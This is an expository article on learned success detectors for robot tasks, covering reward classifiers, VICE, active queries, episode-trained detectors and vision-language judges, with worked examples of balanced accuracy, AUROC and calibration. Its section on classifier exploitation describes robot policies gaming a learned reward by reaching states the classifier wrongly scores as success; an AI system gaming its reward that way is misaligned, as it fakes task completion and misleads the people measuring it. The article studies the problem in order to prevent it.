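# Learned success detectors for robot tasks: reward classifiers, episode-trained models and vision-language judges

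## What a success detector does and how its accuracy is measured

A success detector is a learned model that takes a recording of a robot's attempt at a task and returns whether the task succeeded, or the probability that it did. Almost every stage of robot learning depends on this judgement, but a robot's own sensors rarely supply it because they measure the position of the arm and the forces on it, rather than the outcome of the task.

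*PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) trains a robot arm to put a 3D-printed peg in a hole about 2 mm wider than the peg. Each episode (one attempt from start to finish, with its camera images) begins with the peg already in the gripper, and two cameras on the wrist point down at the work. When the episode ends, the peg may be fully in the hole or leaning on the rim, and the two can look much alike in a small image from the wrist. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) gives a peg that stops just short of insertion as an example of the inconspicuous failures that robots produce in ordinary operation.

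An engineer can sometimes write the success check for a peg insertion by hand. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for High Precision Assembly Tasks* (2017), the insertion is complete if the peg has moved down by more than 19 mm since the start. That rule works for one peg and one depth of hole. There is no comparable number for a cloth that should cover an object. The usual alternative is for a person to judge each attempt, as in *Event2Reward* (2026), where a human operator decides whether each plug is fully seated in its socket. But a single experiment can produce hundreds or thousands of attempts, as Navasardyan and colleagues point out, and the person has to watch them all.

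The person also has to decide what counts as success. For a memory module, *Event2Reward* defines success as the module sitting fully in its slot, whether or not the retaining clips have engaged. A stricter criterion would also require the clips to be engaged. A detector's verdict on the episode can be right or wrong only once someone has chosen the criterion.

The verdict has four main uses. In reinforcement learning, it is the reward that a policy (the learned controller that turns the robot's observations into actions) uses to improve by trial and error. In imitation learning, it can filter the data so that the policy copies only successful episodes. When researchers compare policies, they score each one by the share of its episodes that the detector classifies as successes. While a robot is working, a verdict of failure can trigger another try. Navasardyan and colleagues observe that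 most systems treat the verdict as ground truth in all four uses, although its errors cause different harm in each.

### What goes in and what comes out

A success detector takes camera images as input and, if it serves more than one task, something that identifies the task. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains a separate classifier for each task, using only images from wrist cameras, side cameras or both. *MT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues, 2021) uses one network for many tasks and gives it a task number along with the final image of the episode. A task number can only identify tasks included in training, so detectors meant for general use take a written instruction, which can describe a new task. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) presents a detector that takes the instruction, ten evenly spaced frames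 from the main camera and the last frame from any other camera that was running.

A success detector may output a yes or no, a probability, or a grade. Probabilities are usually converted to yes or no with a threshold. Johannsmeier and Narang give a reward of 1 when their classifier's output exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. This threshold is stricter than the customary 0.5, so it produces fewer false positives (failures called successes) but more false negatives (successes called failures). Grades need a similar conversion. One of the data sources in *FailBench* scores its clips from 1 to 5. Navasardyan and colleagues counted a 5 as success and a 2 or 3 as failure, and discarded the 4s as ambiguous near-completions.

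Detectors also differ in when they run. Kalashnikov and colleagues' network grades an episode once, at its end. The classifiers in the other two reinforcement-learning systems assess the current images during the attempt, and in *PAKT* the policy acts ten times a second. Error rates per image and per episode therefore measure different things, and papers publish both.

### Success as a state and success as behaviour

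Some tasks can be judged from the final scene alone, but others require an action that may leave no trace in that scene. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) covers both kinds. Its real robot inserts and removes gears, and the final scene shows whether a gear is in place. Its simulated household tasks include instructions such as "hit the candle using the pillow", after which the candle and the pillow might be exactly where they were before.

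The distinction changes how to combine the results for short clips into a verdict on the episode. Du and colleagues cut each recording into clips of about seven seconds and classify each clip separately. For the gears, an episode counts as a success if the first clip shows failure and the last shows success. This rule excludes episodes in which the gear was in place from the start and those in which the robot put it in and then pulled it out again. For the household tasks, one successful clip anywhere in the episode is enough.

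That second rule makes false positives more likely, because behaviour-defined success gives a detector more chances to make one. Suppose a detector wrongly calls 5% of failed clips successes and its errors are independent. Over ten failed clips, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real errors within one recording are surely correlated, so the true figure would be lower.

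Kalashnikov and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing only tasks whose success can be judged from the last image. Such tasks can still involve difficult motions. The robots of Luo and colleagues whip a single block out of a Jenga tower and flip an object in a pan. Both motions are fast and hard to learn, but their outcomes are easy to describe. The first succeeds if the block is out and the tower still stands. The second succeeds if the object lies in the pan with its other side up, though judging this requires knowing which side was up at the start. A final image can't show an event that ended before it was taken. Chen notes that even ten frames may miss a brief contact or a spill, and that no number of frames helps when the camera never had the object in view.

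### Three families of detector

The reward classifier, the oldest and smallest of the detectors here, is an image classifier whose output is the reward in reinforcement learning. A person supplies images in which the task is done and images in which it isn't, and a network learns to tell them apart. Kalashnikov and colleagues had their users show near misses as negative examples, such as an object beside the plate instead of on it, because an obviously empty plate would teach the network little about the boundary between success and failure.

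Other detectors learn from whole episodes. People watch recordings and mark whether the robot completed the task, and often when. In the gear data of Du and colleagues, annotators marked every frame in which a task was solved, for all six tasks in every episode. The training images therefore show the robot in motion, with its arm blocking the view and gears being inserted and removed.

The third approach uses a vision-language model (VLM) as a judge of success. A VLM is trained on large amounts of images and text and can answer questions about a picture or video. Du and colleagues insert the task into a fixed question, "Did the robot successfully…?", and take the model's yes or no. The judge can work zero-shot, with no training or examples for the task, or after fine-tuning, which is further training on robot episodes with known outcomes. A fine-tuned judge therefore also learns from labelled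 episodes, but it differs from the other approaches in its earlier training on images and text. A judge can also return a number instead of a word. Chen converts the model's scores for the answers "true" and "false" into a probability, and *TOPReward* (2026) derives a success score from a model's token probabilities, without any success labels.

### Counting the errors

To measure a detector, researchers run it on episodes whose outcome they already know and count. Sensitivity is the share of true successes that the detector calls successes. Specificity is the share of true failures that it calls failures. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two:

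balanced accuracy = ½ (sensitivity + specificity)

Averaging matters when one outcome is more common than the other. Suppose two detectors judge the same 100 episodes, of which 80 are failures and 20 are successes. The first ignores the images and always returns "failure", while the second uses the images but makes some mistakes.

| | Always "failure" | Looks at the images |
|---|---|---|
| Successes called successes (of 20) | 0 | 15 |
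| Failures called failures (of 80) | 80 | 64 |
| Plain accuracy | 80% | 79% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 75% |
| Specificity | 100% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 77.5% |

The detector that ignores the images has the highest plain accuracy, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss, whatever the mix of successes and failures.

RoboFAC-7B is a vision-language model fine-tuned to analyse robot failures. Its developers reported 80.6% accuracy on a test set of 960 failures and 244 successes, where always answering "failure" would score 79.7%. Navasardyan and colleagues ran the model on 30 failures and 30 successes from the same source. It labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures, giving a specificity of 100%, a sensitivity of 7% and a balanced accuracy of 53%. When they weighted the first two rates by the original mix of outcomes, they got 81.1%, half a percentage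 point above the published figure. The published figure was therefore probably calculated correctly, even though the model hardly ever recognised a success.

Balanced accuracy can also mislead. The second detector in the table scores 77.5%, but 16 of the 31 episodes it labels as successes are actually failures. This ratio matters when training on the episodes a detector approves, and it depends on how often the robot succeeds.

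Some methods detect failure instead of success. *Foresight* (2026), for example, gives each episode a failure score. Treating failure as the positive class swaps sensitivity and specificity but doesn't change balanced accuracy.

All of these measures treat the labels as the truth, but the labels have problems too. Human raters in the simulated household of Du and colleagues disagreed so often that human-level balanced accuracy was only around 88%, so a detector that scores 85% there is close to the practical ceiling. Chen had one person label 200 videos from public robot datasets, and 65 of them were too unclear to call. He reasonably left those 65 out of the accuracy figures, so the figures describe only the easier two thirds of the material. Each of the remaining 135 episodes changes accuracy by 0.74 percentage points, so a single episode can reorder detectors that score within a point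 of each other.

### Scores, thresholds and calibration

Sensitivity and specificity depend on the score threshold chosen for declaring success. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written ROC-AUC) does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random scoring has an AUROC of 0.5. On episodes from laboratories and robots outside its robot-specific training, Chen's detector has an AUROC of 0.890 with its usual ten frames and 0.776 with only final frames.

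A detector can rank episodes well and still misclassify many of them if its threshold is poorly chosen. Suppose it gives every success a score between 0.30 and 0.45 and every failure a score below 0.25. Its AUROC is 1 because every success scores higher than every failure. But with a threshold of 0.5, it classifies every episode as a failure, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. Lowering the threshold to 0.28 would make it classify every episode correctly.

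Chen's tables, which use a fixed cut of 0.5 throughout, contain milder cases of the same thing. On episodes from the SO-101, a low-cost robot arm, two general models have almost the same AUROC, 0.975 for TypeSafe Jev 1.14 and 0.978 for Claude Opus 5.5, but their balanced accuracies are 82.9% and 91.9%. On the unfamiliar laboratories and robots, Robometer-4B, a model trained to produce rewards for robots, has an AUROC of 0.818 but a balanced accuracy of only 59.8%, while Cloudflare Clef Flash has a slightly lower AUROC of 0.815 and a balanced accuracy of 71.9%. The most likely explanation for gaps this large is that the scores of the less accurate detector in each pair fall mostly on one side of the cut.

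AUROC therefore indicates how good the verdicts could be with a well-placed threshold, while balanced accuracy measures how good they were with the threshold somebody chose. *TOPReward* reports an AUROC of 0.965 for its best model on 150 successes and 129 failures, but a user would still have to choose a threshold. Even balanced accuracies aren't always comparable with each other. *Foresight* tries several operating points and reports the one with the best cross-validated balanced accuracy, which is more favorable to the detector than fixing the threshold at 0.5 in advance.

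Separately, calibration is how closely a detector's stated probabilities match what happens. If a well-calibrated detector assigns 0.9 to a group of episodes, about nine in ten of them should be successes. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It is computed by sorting the episodes into bins by stated probability (Chen uses ten), taking the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the observed share of successes, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of episodes in each bin. An ECE of zero is ideal, but a detector can easily reach it without telling successes from failures. One that returned 0.2 for each of the 100 episodes in the table above would have an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

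A detector's calibration may get worse under a distribution shift, when the data it is used on differs from the data it was trained on. Chen's detector has an ECE of 0.032 on the SO-101 arm, where the training data included the same physical set-up, and 0.148 on the unfamiliar laboratories and robots. In those unfamiliar settings, its stated probabilities are often lower than the real success rate.

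The standard repair does less for this than one might hope. Chen, like many others, uses temperature scaling, which divides the difference between the model's scores for "true" and "false" by a constant T before converting it into a probability:

p(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_true − z_false) / T))

His T, fitted on validation data, is 0.9, which pushes every probability slightly away from 0.5. (The released model also adds a negligible offset of about one ten-thousandth to each score.) The episodes keep the same ranking, so the AUROC doesn't change, and no probability crosses 0.5, so the verdicts at that threshold don't change either. If a detector's scores drop in a new laboratory, it needs a different threshold or a correction that shifts the scores instead of stretching them. Finding either one requires labeled episodes from that laboratory.

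## Reward classifiers trained on example images of success

The most direct way to get a detector that fits one laboratory is to train it there, on images of the one task the robot has to learn. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, set out the standard recipe for such a reward classifier before they improve on it. Each training image carries a label, y = 1 for success or y = 0 for failure, and the network learns to output a probability p of success by minimising the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the images:

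loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The loss is small when successes get a high p and failures a low one, and it grows without limit as a wrong answer becomes more confident. After training, the classifier scores every state s the robot reaches (here a state is simply the camera image at one moment). The reward is

r(s) = log p(success | s)

The reward is the natural logarithm of the classifier's success probability, so it is 0 when the classifier is certain of success and negative otherwise. It is about −0.1 for a probability of 0.9, −4.6 for 0.01 and −9.2 for 0.0001. The logarithm matters most early in training, when the robot is far from the goal and every probability is close to zero. An increase from 0.0001 to 0.01 is a tiny change in probability, but it raises the reward by 4.6. Singh and colleagues note that log-probabilities often rise smoothly as the robot approaches the goal,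 so the policy gets some guidance before its first success.

That guidance disappears if the classifier's output jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 between two similar images, as neural networks' outputs often do. Singh and colleagues smooth the output with mixup, which trains the classifier on blends of two images and mixes their labels in the same proportions, so a blend of 70% success image and 30% failure image gets the label 0.7. In simulation, mixup improved results a lot for opening a door and picking up a ball, but made them slightly worse for pushing a mug.

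The log reward also has a meaning of its own, which Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, worked out. They treat success as an event that has some probability at each time step. Adding up log-probabilities over an episode gives the logarithm of their product, so a policy that maximises the sum is trying to make the event happen at every step. That suits balancing, but a peg only has to go into its hole once. For "at least once" they derive a different rule, in which Q is the log-probability that success comes now or later:

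Q(now) = log[p + (1 − p) · exp Q(next)]

They tested both rules on a simulated running robot with a target position, using hand-written event probabilities. The robot's average distance from the target was nearly the same under both rules (1.35 for "at least once" and 1.33 for "every step"), but its closest approach was 0.97 under "at least once" and 2.01 under "every step".

Other systems turn the classifier's output into a mostly binary reward. In *Learning Multimodal Contact-Rich Skills from Demonstrations Without Reward Engineering*, Balakuntala, Kaur and colleagues (2021) give a reward of 1 when the output p is above a threshold and p − 1 when it is below. To avoid labelling failures by hand, they take negatives from the first 30% of each demonstration video, reasonably assuming that the peeling or writing is not finished by then. These frames are plentiful but easy to classify, and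 the researchers warn that a classifier needs many negatives to keep the policy from fooling it.

### Classifier exploitation

Cross-entropy training controls the classifier's output only on images like those in the training set. On other images the output could be anything, and a test set from the same collection won't reveal the problem. Reinforcement learning will, because it produces new states and steers the policy towards those that score highest. The policy can then learn to reach states that the classifier wrongly classifies as successes, which is called classifier exploitation. For example, a classifier for pushing a mug onto a coaster might have learned to rely on where the arm ends after a good push. The policy could then collect the reward by moving the arm there without pushing the mug.

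A false negative slows learning because the robot gets no reward for a success. A false positive rewards a failure and teaches the policy to repeat it, so a failure that was rarely misclassified in the test set can become the policy's usual behaviour.

Fu and colleagues tested a classifier whose negatives came from a policy moving at random. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot had to crawl to a goal 3 m away. Policies trained on the classifier's score finished an average of 2.71 m from the goal under the "every step" rule and 3.93 m away under "at least once", farther than they started. In another task, an arm had to push a cylinder to a target, and the policies trained on the classifier also failed.

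A robot can also fail for reasons other than exploiting its reward classifier. In Singh and colleagues' simulated door task, training with a plain classifier failed in four of five runs, but so did reinforcement learning with the true success signal, presumably because the robot hardly ever opened the door by chance. Comparing a learned reward with the true one while keeping everything else fixed gives better evidence of exploitation. *CriticHack* (2026) does this with Robometer, a far larger reward model, and finds 9.2 percentage points more wrong-object failures under the learned reward, so the problem isn't limited to small classifiers.

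According to Singh and colleagues, the negative examples must cover the entire state space to fully prevent the policy from exploiting the classifier. Nobody can photograph every possible failure in advance, so both of the main remedies add training images from the states the policy visits as it learns.

### VICE: the policy's own states as failures

Variational inverse control with events (VICE), a method from Fu and colleagues, starts with only examples of success. It runs the policy, trains the classifier to separate the success examples from the states the policy has just reached, improves the policy against the updated classifier, and repeats. If the classifier wrongly scores one of the policy's states as a success, that state is added to the failures in the next round and its score drops. *SERL* (2024), a software package for robot reinforcement learning, describes VICE as one way to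 obtain a reward and compares it to a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates fake examples and another learns to tell them from real ones.

The classifier in VICE, called a discriminator, has a particular form:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

Here f is the number the network learns, and π(a | s) is the probability (strictly, the probability density) with which the current policy takes action a in state s. Dividing D by 1 − D cancels the denominator and leaves exp f / π, so

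log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s)

Fu and colleagues use the left-hand side as the reward. As the right-hand side shows, this is the learned score f plus a bonus for actions the policy seldom takes, which keeps the policy from settling too early. Once training has converged, f equals the log-probability of success and has the same role as log p did for the plain classifier.

With VICE, the four-legged robot finished 0.64 m from its goal under the first rule and 0.62 m under the second. Policies trained on the true success signal finished farther away, at 1.61 m and 1.01 m. The order was the same in the pushing task, with average final distances of 0.09 for VICE, 0.17 for the true signal and 0.25 for the plain classifier under "every step". In a simple maze, however, policies trained on the true signal did better than VICE. A true signal of 0 or 1 gives the policy no information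 until it first succeeds, whereas a learned score can rise before then. This difference probably matters more when the task is harder to solve by chance.

The original VICE needed too much data for a real robot. Fu and colleagues used 500 success examples for the four-legged robot, 1,000 for the maze and 10,000 for pushing. Singh and colleagues put the usual number for image tasks at around 50,000, well above the number used for either image task in the 2018 paper. Each example also had to include the action taken, and the negatives had to come from the current policy, which meant millions of steps. Singh and colleagues removed both of these requirements by sampling the missing actions from the current policy and drawing negatives from the replay buffer, which stores the robot's past experience. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) later trained a variant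 on 200 goal images per task, which took under an hour to collect.

A different cost comes from labelling everything the policy does as failure, because a good policy succeeds. Its successes then enter training as failures, alongside near-identical success examples with the opposite label. The effect is easy to work out for a classifier that judges states only and trains on batches containing equal numbers of examples and policy states. The output that minimises its loss is

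D*(s) = p_ex(s) / (p_ex(s) + p_π(s))

where p_ex(s) and p_π(s) are the frequencies of state s among the examples and among the policy's states. If a share q of the policy's states are successes that look like the examples, then p_π = q · p_ex for those states, and

D*(success) = 1 / (1 + q)

When 1% of the policy's states are successes, a success has an ideal score of 0.99. That score falls to 0.91 at 10% and 0.67 at 50%. When every state is a success, it is 0.5, because the classifier can no longer distinguish the policy's states from the examples. Actual failures never occur among the examples, so their ideal score stays at zero.

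Successes therefore still score higher than failures, so the reward still favours them, but their scores fall as q rises. With a fixed threshold of 0.85, every success would count as a failure once q passed about 18%. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023), which takes its success examples from the last frames of demonstrations, uses −log(1 − D) as the reward. This reward is 4.6 at a score of 0.99 but only 0.69 at a score of 0.5, so the same success earns less as the policy improves. Old failures in a replay buffer keep q low for a while and delay the decline. Still, a VICE classifier is better suited to guiding training than to counting successes afterwards.

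Early in training the opposite problem arises, because the policy is so poor that the classifier can separate its states from the examples almost perfectly. Every state then scores close to zero, so the reward gives the policy no signal about how to improve. *Self-Improving Robots* calls regularising the classifier critical for this reason, and mixup is one way to do it.

### Active queries: a person labels the likeliest success

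Singh and colleagues' own remedy uses a person sparingly. At fixed intervals, their method takes all the states since the last query and picks the one the classifier rates most likely to be a success:

k = argmax over t of log p(success | s_t)

A person labels that image yes or no. The labeled image is added to the training set, the classifier trains a little more, and learning continues.

Active learning, or choosing which data to label, usually picks the example the model is least sure about, here one with a probability near one half. Singh and colleagues found that this worked poorly. It suits a classifier that should be accurate everywhere, but training pulls the policy towards whatever receives the highest reward. A failure scored at 0.99 receives a reward of −0.01, while one scored at 0.5 receives −0.69, so the most damaging false positives are the failures with the highest scores.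 When the highest-scoring examples are labelled instead, a "no" removes one of these false positives and a "yes" adds a success example, which is scarce. Queries near one half would mostly find more failures, which the robot already produces in large numbers.

Active queries deal with false positives but do little about false negatives. If the robot succeeds in a way the classifier scores at 0.05, that image will probably never rank highest, so the person will never get to correct the score. The first success images therefore need to show all the ways of succeeding that the user cares about.

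Using queries alone also leaves nearly all of the robot's experience unused, because the person labels only about one state in a thousand. The combined method, VICE-RAQ (reinforcement learning with active queries), keeps VICE's automatic negatives and adds the queries. It adds the image to the success examples if the person answers "yes" and changes nothing if the answer is "no", since VICE already treats the state as a failure.

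The confirmed success also stays in the replay buffer, where it is labeled a failure. This does limited harm because there are far fewer success examples than stored states. In the pushing task below, there are roughly 100 success examples and 6,200 stored states by the end, so if half of each batch comes from each group, training draws any one success example about 60 times as often as any one stored state.

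### Results on a real robot

Singh and colleagues compared the methods on a Sawyer arm whose policy received only an 84 × 84 pixel colour image, without joint angles or gripper position. The robot had to push a mug fully onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box without wrinkles, and put a book into any empty slot on a shelf. The success rates come from 10 trials per task.

| | Pushing | Draping | Bookshelf |
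|---|---|---|---|
| Success images at the start | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Queries to a person | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Robot time | about 1.5 hours | about 4 hours | about 3 hours |
| VICE with queries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Queries alone | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| VICE alone | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Plain classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The gap between the top and bottom methods, 30 successes in 30 trials against none in 30, is convincing. The middle rows are less certain because they appear to rest on one training run per method and task, and in simulation the results for queries alone and VICE alone both varied widely across each method's five runs. In the table, queries seem to matter more for pushing and automatic negatives more for the bookshelf, but a second run could well have changed that. The perfect scores are also imprecise, since 10 successes in 10 trials is compatible with a true success rate as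 low as 69% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval).

For draping, Singh and colleagues also tried replacing the success images with a hand-written reward based on the distance between the gripper and its final position. The gripper went straight to that position, but the cloth didn't drape. For the bookshelf, the success images showed books in more than one slot, and the policy learned to use whichever slot was usually nearest. A single goal image would have forced it to use the same slot every time.

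### Recursive classification

VICE and active queries both build a reward model and then hand its output to a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, skip the reward model. Their classifier C(s, a) doesn't judge whether the present image shows success. It predicts whether success will follow if the robot takes action a in state s and then continues with its policy. They set up the training so that

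C(s, a) / (1 − C(s, a)) = probability of future success

with a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, that makes distant success count for less. The probability can't exceed 1, so the ideal C never exceeds one half, and one half here means certain success.

The difficulty is that nobody has labelled which states lead to success later. The update gets round this by using the classifier's own prediction one step ahead. For a recorded step from s to s′, with the policy's next action a′, it computes

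w = C(s′, a′) / (1 − C(s′, a′))

and then takes a gradient step to reduce

(1 − γ) · CE(C(s*, a*); 1) + (1 + γw) · CE(C(s, a); γw / (1 + γw))

CE is the cross-entropy between the prediction before the semicolon and the target after it, s* is a success example, and a* is an action the current policy would take in s*. The first term pushes the classifier's output towards 1 on the success examples. The second gives every ordinary step a target that depends on C at the next step. If C is 0.4 at the next step, w is 0.67, and with γ = 0.99 the current target is 0.398. If C is 0 at the next step, the current target is also 0. Over many updates, high values spread backwards from the success examples to the actions that lead to them. The policy learns to choose actions with a high C.

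Eysenbach and colleagues report that this method solved tasks on which VICE and several other methods failed, such as picking up a hammer and knocking in a nail. It also has fewer settings to tune. But although the method trains a policy from success examples, C now estimates an action's prospects of success, so it is no longer a success detector in the usual sense. Counting how many episodes succeeded still requires a separate detector.

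The paper also brings out an assumption that earlier methods, VICE among them, made without stating it. Success examples show which states count as success, but not how reliably each of them does, because that depends on how often the person who supplied them was in each state to begin with:

p(success | s) = p_user(s | success) · p_user(success) / p_user(s)

How often the person visits each state is unknown, so the usual approach is to assume that they visit states as often as the robot does. But someone demonstrating a tidy room will mostly put things on shelves at eye level, while a robot may work mainly near the floor. The assumption would then lead the robot to rate high shelves as more successful than low ones. Eysenbach and colleagues offer a version designed for the worst possible mismatch, and also report that the ordinary version worked in some experiments that violated the assumption.

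### The fixed classifier, with a person present

Recent robot systems have largely returned to plain classifiers, trained before the policy on both successes and failures. The best-known example is HIL-SERL, by Luo and colleagues. An operator steers the robot through the task and clicks a button when it is complete, which labels those images 1 and all others 0. About ten attempts of ten seconds each give roughly 200 positive and 1,000 negative images in about five minutes. A ResNet-10, a small image network pretrained on ImageNet photos, extracts features from each image, and a two-layer network uses them to classify the image as success or failure. Training takes 100 iterations with cross-entropy loss. For some tasks, the team then recorded more images of the kinds the classifier got wrong, both false positives and false negatives.

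Luo and colleagues published an accuracy for each classifier:

| Task | Cameras the classifier used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Memory module insertion | two wrist | 97% |
| SSD assembly | two wrist, one side | 95% |
| USB grasp and insertion | one side | 96% |
| Cable clipping | two wrist | 97% |
| Shelf side panels | two side for each panel | 97% |
| Shelf top panel | three side | 95% |
| Car dashboard | two wrist, one side | 98% |
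| Object handover | one side | 99% |
| Timing belt | two side | 96% |
| Object flipping | one wrist | 97% |

The Jenga task is missing because it had no classifier: a person judged each episode at its end.

These are accuracies per image, and with five failures for every success, a classifier that always answered "failure" would score 83%. If the evaluation images had the same mix as the training images, 95% accuracy could mean that the classifier missed 30% of the successes and made no other errors, or that it accepted 6% of the failures and missed no successes. The second case is much worse for a reward because the policy acts ten times a second, so a failed ten-second attempt gives the classifier 100 chances of a false positive. Even if it wrongly accepted only one failure image in 100, and its errors were independent, 63% of such attempts would receive at least one false reward.

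Yet the policies trained on these classifiers reached 100% success on every task in the table, after one to six hours of training. The training setup probably explains much of this. Half of each training batch comes from a buffer of human demonstrations and corrections, which keeps steering the policy towards real successes. A person also watches the training and takes over when the robot gets stuck or does something undesirable. The policy therefore has far less opportunity to find strange states that the classifier scores highly than it had in the experiments of 2018 and 2019.

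Choosing negative examples carefully also helps. Johannsmeier and Narang collect about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative images per task, and deliberately include half-finished insertions, parts seated at an angle and memory modules touching the wrong slot among the negatives. They say these images reduce false positives and make the reward considerably more reliable. Their classifier stays frozen while the policy learns, so any errors it makes in situations the operator did not anticipate go uncorrected.

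Other laboratories have copied the recipe almost unchanged. In *HACTS*, a paper about a low-cost device for guiding a robot arm by hand, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained the classifier for a bin-closing task on 200 positive and about 1,000 negative images from a front and a wrist camera. An episode ends when the classifier's output exceeds 0.85. They call that output a logit, in which case the threshold corresponds to a probability of only 0.70. After 45 minutes of reinforcement learning, success rose from 50% to 80% over 10 trials. Chance could easily produce that three-trial difference, so the experiment is better evidence that the recipe transfers to another robot than of how well it works there.

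In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, a later paper from the same laboratory, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) address the weakness of the frozen classifier. They observe that a classifier with 95% precision after offline training (95% of the images it labels as successes really are successes) can still produce many false positives and false negatives once the policy is running. They attribute this observation to Luo and colleagues, whose own figures are accuracies. Their "ever-correcting" classifier therefore keeps learning. When the operator notices a wrong label, they press a foot pedal to correct it, and the classifier retrains on the corrected data.

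This is close to the active queries of 2019, except that the person now finds the errors instead of answering questions about selected images. The operator can also correct the classifier when it fails to reward a success, an error those queries miss, but someone has to watch the whole run. It is unclear how much the correction adds. Zhao and colleagues report large gains over HIL-SERL, including 100% against 0% at hanging a decorative knot on a hook, but they describe the correcting classifier as critical for all the reinforcement-learning methods they compare. The gains are therefore better evidence for the new learning algorithm than for the classifier.

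### One task and one camera set-up

Each of these classifiers is built for a single task. Singh and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. Nothing the classifier learns about mugs and coasters helps with books and shelves, although the tasks have much in common. HIL-SERL even assigns different cameras to the two side panels of the same shelf.

The classifier also depends on the camera setup. Luo and colleagues crop every image to the region that matters and shrink it to 128 × 128 pixels, so the network learns what success looks like from one camera position, with one crop and one table in view. The accuracies of 95% to 99% were measured on images from the same setup and don't show how the classifier would perform if someone bumped the camera. A laboratory has to collect images and retrain for each new task, and probably also after moving the camera, though the direct tests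 of camera movement used detectors trained on whole episodes.

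## Detectors trained on labelled episodes, and what a moved camera does to them

A laboratory with many tasks can train one detector for all of them. Kalashnikov and colleagues did this in 2021 for MT-Opt, a system in which seven robot arms learned twelve lifting and placing tasks. The robots lifted either any object or a particular one, such as a plastic carrot, from a bin, and placed objects anywhere on a divided plate or in a chosen section of it. The detector receives a task number along with the final view of an episode, so it can judge the same view for every task in turn.

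The final view consists of three images taken at the same moment. One comes from the camera over the robot's shoulder, which the policy also uses. The other two come from side cameras that only the detector uses, added because even people often couldn't tell from a single camera whether a task had succeeded.

### Example outcomes and later corrections

To introduce a task, a person shows what its outcome looks like, without demonstrating how to reach it. For placing an object on a plate, they film one video in which something is on the plate in every frame and a matching video in which the plate is always empty. They film more pairs for about half an hour, changing the lighting, objects and background each time. The pairing keeps the network from learning accidental cues. For example, the person's hands appear in both videos, so their presence can't indicate success.

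Old episodes can also provide examples. A robot that practises lifting any object will sometimes lift a carrot, so people can relabel those episodes for the carrot task.

Once the first version of the detector is in use, the robots run into scenes that it misjudges. The light or the background may have changed, or the policy may have found a new kind of outcome. People label images from these episodes, add them to the training set and retrain the detector until it is reliable. Kalashnikov and colleagues ended up with about 5,000 labelled images per task. Some labels follow logically from others. For example, if a person labels an image as showing a lifted carrot, it is a success for "lift any object" and a failure for "lift the banana".

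The detector was tested on all the images from one robot, which were kept out of training. Its false-positive rate was at most 2% on every task. Its false-negative rate was usually between 0% and 5%, but reached 7% for lifting the milk and 10% for placing an object in the top-left section of the plate. Balanced accuracy ranged from 95% to 99.5% across tasks.

Those are good figures, but most of the tasks rarely succeeded, so even a low false-positive rate can make failures a sizeable share of the episodes labelled as successes. The test images for lifting the bottle included 430 successes and 6,042 failures. With 5% false negatives and 1% false positives, the detector would label about 409 of the successes and 60 of the failures as successes, so roughly one in eight of those labels would be wrong. The test was also fairly easy. Leaving out a whole robot is harder than leaving out random images,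 as Kalashnikov and colleagues point out, but all seven robots had the same arm, the same kind of bins and the same three camera positions.

### One episode, several tasks

Because the detector can grade any episode for any task, one recording can train the policy on several tasks. Suppose a robot tries to lift any object and lifts a sausage. The system copies the episode for each relevant task and uses the detector's grade for that task as the copy's reward. The episode counts as a success for "lift any object" and "lift the sausage", and as a failure for "lift the carrot". Kalashnikov and colleagues call this task impersonation.

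The researchers share an episode only with tasks that belong to the same skill, lifting or placing. With this rule, policies succeeded 58% of the time on average, against 55% with no sharing and 35% when every episode was shared with all twelve tasks. On the six tasks with the least data, the averages were 50%, 42% and 21%. The researchers attribute the poor results of sharing everything to dilution. An episode about placing food on a plate is a correct example of failing to lift a carrot, but it doesn't show how carrot lifting goes wrong, and thousands of such episodes crowd out the informative failures.

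The robots had made 5,400 attempts at lifting the sausage, of which 800 succeeded. Episodes collected for lifting any object added another 11,200 successful sausage lifts and about 740,000 failures. A policy trained only to lift the sausage, on all 12,000 successes and the 4,600 failures from the original attempts, succeeded 3% of the time. The twelve-task policy, which also learned from the added failures, succeeded 39% of the time. Some of that gain may come from learning eleven other tasks at the same time rather than from the added failures.

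When data is reused on this scale, even a low false-positive rate can produce many false successes. On outcomes from other tasks, the sausage detector had a false-positive rate of about 1%. If that rate held for the 740,000 borrowed failures, about 7,400 of them would enter training as successes, compared with the 11,200 successes counted there.

Old episodes don't help with a task unlike anything in them. When the team added lifting a cloth and covering an object with it, no stored episode contained a success, so the robots had to make 11,000 new attempts at lifting and 3,000 at covering. With seven robots, this took less than a day.

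### Cheaper marks and harder objects

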